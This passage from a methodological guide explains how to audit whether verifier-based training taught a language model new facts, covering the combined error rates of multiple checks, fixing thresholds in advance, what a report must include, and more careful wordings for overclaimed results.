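| Number of checks | Combined sensitivity | Combined false-positive rate | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
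| 2 | 80% | 10% | 58 |
| 5 | 97.5% | 23% | 78 |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 46% | 95 |

With twelve checks, the evaluators would flag 95 answers, the same number as in the worked audit, even though only 65 were latent rather than 117. A count of answers that passed "at least one check" therefore means little without the number of checks and their combined error rates.

Adding checks usually raises sensitivity by less than the formula predicts, because real checks tend to miss the same obscure facts. False positives can overlap too, such as when a famous name passes every check. Evaluators should therefore measure the combined rates directly, by running all the checks on the control facts and counting a success on any check, as they do for the audited answers.

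Evaluators also have to choose the checks and every cut-off before they see the results. If someone adds a thirteenth prompt because twelve found nothing, or lowers a probe's cut-off to include a few more answers, the measured error rates no longer apply. Evaluators can try prompts and cut-offs on a separate set of questions first. If they think of a better check later, they can report it separately as exploratory.

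### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about the verifier's contribution only if the report includes:

- the exact base model, the later checkpoint, the prompts, the sampling settings and the token limits;
- how many questions went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and how many of these changes fresh samples confirmed;
- the number of answers in each of the four cells;
- the checks and thresholds, and when the evaluators fixed them;
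- the combined sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the control facts behind them;
- the corrected estimate, with a range;
- the gain from each substitute, with the number of runs, their average and their spread.

Some common wordings claim more than such an audit can support:

| Wording | Problem | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| "The verifier taught the fact" | The verifier only scored answers to other questions | "After training, the model gave an answer that our checks had not found in the base model" |
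| "The model knew it all along" | Passing one check may be luck, and earlier training may have added the answer | "Before this training, the model ranked the answer above all 40 wrong candidates" |
| "The model did not know the answer" | The checks miss some answers that the model holds | "None of 1,000 samples contained the answer, and a probe did not rank it first" |
| "Random rewards work just as well" | The result may hold for only one model, test or algorithm | "For this model and test, random rewards achieved 74% of the gain on average over eight runs" |

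It can be fair to say that the verifier "taught" the model an answer if the audited question was in the training set, because the verifier's rewards can then single out the right answer from the model's guesses.
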